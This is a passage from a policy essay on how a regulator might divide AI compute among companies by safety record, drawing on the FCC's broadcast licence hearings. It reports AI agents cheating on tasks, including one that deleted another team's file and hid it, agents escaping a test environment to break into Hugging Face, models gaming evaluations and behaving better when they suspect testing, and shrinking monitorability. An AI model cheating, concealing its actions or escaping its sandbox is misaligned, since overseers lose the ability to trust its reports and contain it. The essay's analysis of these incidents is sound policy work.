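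The two disagreed more about how much each item should count than about what Anthropic had done. A regulator ranking several companies would face the same argument about all of them, and, as at the FCC after 1965, different weights on the same scores could produce different winners. Some of the merits are also hard to put on one scale. OpenAI's newest model did best in a December comparison of how often AI agents cheat. In July, however, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. The two facts concern different models and different kinds of failure, and nobody has worked out how to weigh one against the other.

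Publishing the weight given to each safety practice would make the outcome predictable, but to set the weights well, a regulator would need to know how much each practice reduces the risk. The FCC could have learned something similar by studying the stations it had licensed, but it never did. An AI regulator cannot wait for several catastrophes to learn which practices would have prevented them, so it would have to reason from smaller incidents, which may have different causes.

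Companies' own safety arguments don't provide a common scale either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, and grades many of them and their parts with terms such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". One company may use these terms consistently, but a regulator would still have to decide whether its "very unlikely" was better than a rival's "unlikely". The adjectives used to describe Cowles Broadcasting's service caused the same problem.

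### What outsiders could measure in 2026

METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but attributed this mostly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

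If a company's models are safe mainly because they are weak, a regulator who awards compute by ranking companies on present risk will favor the one with the weakest models. Giving that company the most compute would help it build stronger models, for which its safeguards might be no better than anyone else's.

In November, METR reviewed a different part of the same report, this time with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had written itself and updated since its previous report. If informed people can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold it wrote, they will find it even harder to agree on which of two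 companies is further from danger.

Some comparisons between companies are much firmer. In early December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models from many developers behave on its tests. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. For the cheating test, 20 models attempted ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

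OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, and Gray Swan ran the same test on all the models, so no company graded its own. But the test compared models, and a regulator would be ranking companies. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, so Google's rank would depend on whether the regulator judged it by its newest model, its best or its most widely used. A model that rarely cheats on office tasks may also be dangerous in situations the test doesn't cover.

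Models can distort the tests as well. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, which can make a model look more able than it is. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which could make it look safer than it is.

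Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether its training just taught the models to game them. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims because most are too imprecise to prove or disprove. A prize for the best score would make the gaming problem worse. In *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit warned that applicants would feign whatever traits the FCC rewarded, and an AI company can train its product to do so.

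### Promises

Broadcasters who won hearings often fell far short of their promises, and AI companies have already retreated from some safety promises that nobody could enforce. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Calvin complained, among other things, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

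Both companies made these promises without being offered anything in return. A contest would give them reason to promise more, and after winning they would have the same reasons to back away from those promises.

A compute regulator could enforce companies' promises better than the FCC did with its single report on integration. It could release compute a few months at a time, judge each company by what it had done with the last installment, and give no credit for plans.

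Checks would have to be frequent because companies can switch chips between uses. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal work. An annual inspection would reveal little about the rest of the year. Even with continuous records, a company could relabel some capabilities research as safety work. So broken promises would probably recur, but inspectors would catch the crudest kinds.

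### Favoritism

The usual remedy for ex parte contact is to make everyone argue on a public record. That would be difficult in a safety contest because so much of the evidence is secret. METR had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible aim. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

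A losing applicant in a broadcast hearing could read its rival's exhibits and cross-examine the rival's witnesses, but the loser of a contest decided on evidence it couldn't see would have to trust whoever had seen it. An official who wanted to favor one company would only have to choose the more favorable of two reasonable interpretations of that evidence.

The assessor would also need private contact with companies as part of the job. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and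 that it works from a research center where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

A law could give evaluators access that no company could revoke. It would do less to reduce evaluators' ties to the companies, because people qualified to judge frontier models have often worked with the people who build them. Landis saw the same difficulty at the FCC.

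Officials may also want something other than safety from a company, as the disputes of 2026 over particular models suggested. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related objection to an international plan from the AI Futures Project. The plan describes at length how governments would monitor everyone's use of compute, but has almost nothing on how they would decide which uses to allow. The essay concludes that the more powerful government would get its way. One of the planners replied that even this would be better than the present situation. The essay's objection is stronger for a contest among companies, because a company cannot bargain with its regulator as one great power bargains with another.

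### Incumbents

Challengers at the FCC had only promises to set against an incumbent's record. A newcomer to frontier AI would be in an even weaker position, because the law would forbid it to train the models it would need to build a record. It could point to its conduct with smaller models, but that may not be a good guide to how it would handle frontier models. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

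A large share of compute would also help a company win the next review. If two companies held 60 and 40 percent of the total and each spent a tenth of its share on safety work, the larger would produce six units of work and the smaller four. A regulator who compared the results would prefer the larger company, though neither had tried harder. Measuring effort in proportion to size would correct for this, but a regulator concerned about catastrophe presumably cares about results.

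Customers would add to the pressure to leave shares alone. By late 2026, taking away a leading developer's compute would have disrupted many businesses that used its models every day, whereas viewers in Boston only had to adjust to a new owner of Channel 5. An incumbent developer could therefore expect at least as much protection as the FCC gave a passable television station. It would help that the regulator, unlike the FCC, could reduce a share without taking all of it.

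### What rivals would spend

Economists often analyze such contests with a model by Gordon Tullock, an early scholar of rent-seeking. In the simplest version, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, a company that spends x while the others together spend S can expect to gain Vx/(x + S) − x. It will raise its spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected prize. When n equal rivals all do this, each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n.

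Four companies competing for compute rights worth $10 billion would therefore spend $1.875 billion each, or $7.5 billion in total. If one of them spent $400 million more, its chance of winning would rise from 25 percent to about 28.8 percent, adding only $380 million to its expected winnings. If it spent $400 million less, it would lose about $420 million in expected winnings. Two companies would spend $5 billion in total and ten would spend $9 billion, so having few applicants limits total spending less than one might hope.

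If each company got a share of the compute in proportion to its spending, instead of a chance at all of it, the companies would bear less risk but spend just as much, because the same formula would apply. Putting less at stake would help more. If the regulator divided nine-tenths of the compute by a fixed rule and held a contest only for the rest, the prize would be worth $1 billion and the four companies would spend $750 million in total.

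Hazlett notes that economists considered the spending on FCC licenses unambiguously wasteful, because owners resold the licenses afterward, so the contest did not settle who would hold them. In a safety contest, the $7.5 billion might buy better security, more testing and closer monitoring, which would benefit everyone and might be worth having.

Whether companies would spend their money on safety or on looking safe depends on what raises their scores. If a dollar spent on consultants, polished reports and practice for the tests raises a company's score more than a dollar spent on safety, the money will go to the consultants, and a company that spends it on safety instead will lose compute to its competitors. KPMG's finding about motions suggests that broadcast applicants faced a similar choice. If the contest had been held in 2026, much of the money would probably have gone to appearances,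 because outsiders could measure so little about a company's safety.

Even with good measures of safety, a ranking would give companies a reason not to publish their safety research, a problem the FCC never had to consider. According to Cotra, AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because legal and social obstacles make private sharing difficult. A company that published a better way to monitor its models would help its rivals overtake it in the ranking. The regulator could give credit for publishing, but the credit would have to outweigh the compute that the company risked losing.

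### Where compute differs from a broadcast channel

The FCC's critics proposed selling licenses to the highest bidder instead. Price is a worse substitute for judgment in AI than in broadcasting, because safety mostly protects people who are not party to the sale. An AI developer that loses control of a model can lose no more than it owns, so if a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least 95 percent of the loss. The failure of the hearings is therefore a reason to find some other way to protect the public, but it does not justify leaving safety to the market.

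Because compute is divisible and adjustable, penalties can also be small. The FCC's strongest sanction was to take a channel away, which it rarely did. A compute regulator could cut a careless company's share by a tenth and restore it when the company fixed the problem. A small penalty is easier to impose and does less harm if the regulator is wrong. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government regularly measure frontier capabilities and adjust its compute rules accordingly, keeping some tests private so the results are harder to game.

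Officials could also abuse the same flexibility. An official who can change a company's share every month has twelve chances a year to ask for a favor, and may never have to issue a decision that a court could review. If adjustments followed a published formula, officials would have much less to offer in return for favors.

Few companies would apply, perhaps four to ten. A regulator could examine each one closely and repeatedly, which the FCC could not have done with thousands of stations. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that assessing a whole company periodically was much more promising for misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release. But a small group of companies would also find it easier to agree to bid low or to oppose the regulator together.

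Finally, inspectors can audit what an AI company does in more detail than the FCC could ever define or check good broadcasting. They can count chips, read usage records and watch how staff respond to an incident, and courts would probably not treat a limit on chips quite as they would an order about television programs. But auditing reduces customers' privacy. The LessWrong essay objects that the monitoring in the AI Futures Project's international plan would let governments read nearly everything that people ask AI systems to do. A rule about how much compute goes to each purpose would require less intrusive records, but they would be easier to falsify.

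### Four designs

The FCC used a version of each of the four designs below, and each would need something different to work for compute.

| Design | Nearest FCC example | What it would need for compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended comparison | Broadcast hearings | Independent judges, firm deadlines, evidence that rivals can challenge | Favoritism and delay |
| Published points | Noncommercial stations since 2000 | Checkable facts that still indicate safety once companies aim for them | Companies working to the list |
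| Qualification, then auction | Mobile licenses since 1994 | A credible minimum standard, payment in cash, a limit on each company's share | No reward for exceeding the minimum |
| Equal conditions on all holders | Construction deadlines | A measurable rule, continuous records, certain penalties | No method for dividing a fixed total |

An open-ended comparison makes sense only if the judges know more about safety than anyone could write into a rule. Skilled evaluators may well know more, but METR's reviews suggest that even those with deep access remain unsure of their conclusions, and a losing company would quote those doubts in its appeal. Rivals could challenge the evidence more easily if they could appoint cleared experts to read the secret parts. An open-ended comparison would do the least harm on a small scale. If a contest covered only 5 percent of a $10 billion total, four rivals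 would together spend about $375 million competing for it, and a corrupt or mistaken decision would move little compute.

Under a point system, companies could work out their own scores, and officials would have less room for favoritism. Points might go to a company that had passed an independent security audit, reported incidents on time or kept its cheating rate on private tests below a stated level. Companies would then fight over single points. If three companies had nine, six and five points and received compute in proportion, the leader would hold 45 percent. A tenth point would raise that to 47.6 percent. If the compute were worth $10 billion in total, the increase would be worth about $260 million, enough to make it worth litigating what counts as reporting on time.

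The regulator would also have to retire criteria that had stopped working, which the FCC failed to do with integration. Each year it could publish a comparison of companies' scores with their later incidents, and drop any criterion that did not predict incidents. With so few companies, though, the comparison might not be very informative for several years.

If companies had to qualify before bidding, the regulator would judge each against a standard and let the auction price determine how the compute was divided. Because there would be few bidders and the product is dangerous, it could examine every company before the auction, whereas the FCC examines only the winners afterward. It could also help the companies improve. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, the second of which took account of changes METR expected the company to make. Helping one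 applicant this way during a contest would be unfair to the others, but an examiner could properly help every company meet the same standard.

Bidding rules that limited each company to 40 percent of the compute would leave some for at least three companies. Short leases paid in advance would keep the regulator from becoming a creditor of the companies it polices, as the FCC was with NextWave. They would also let it turn away a company whose standards had slipped without a long fight over property. But the outcome would still depend heavily on the minimum standard, so Westover's objection to safety cases applies here too. If the standard is too low, the auction will sell the compute to the richest company that meets it.

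Setting the same conditions for every company, such as a maximum share of compute for capabilities research, would require the least of the regulator, because it would not need to know which company was safest. It would still have to define the restricted activity, monitor how each company used its chips and punish violations predictably. These tasks are hard, but they are closer to what auditors already do.

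A percentage limit would weaken quickly as companies bought more chips. Larsen and Dean give the example of a 15 percent cap on capabilities research at a company that had devoted 64 percent of its compute to it. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 percent of it would equal 60 percent of the original total after a year. Soon after that, the company would be using as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the cap.

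The government could tighten the percentage on a schedule, or it could fix the total and again have to decide how to divide it. Dividing it according to past use would need no judgment of merit but would shut out newcomers. To let them in, the government could give existing developers most of the total under equal conditions and auction the rest on short leases to any company that met the same conditions.
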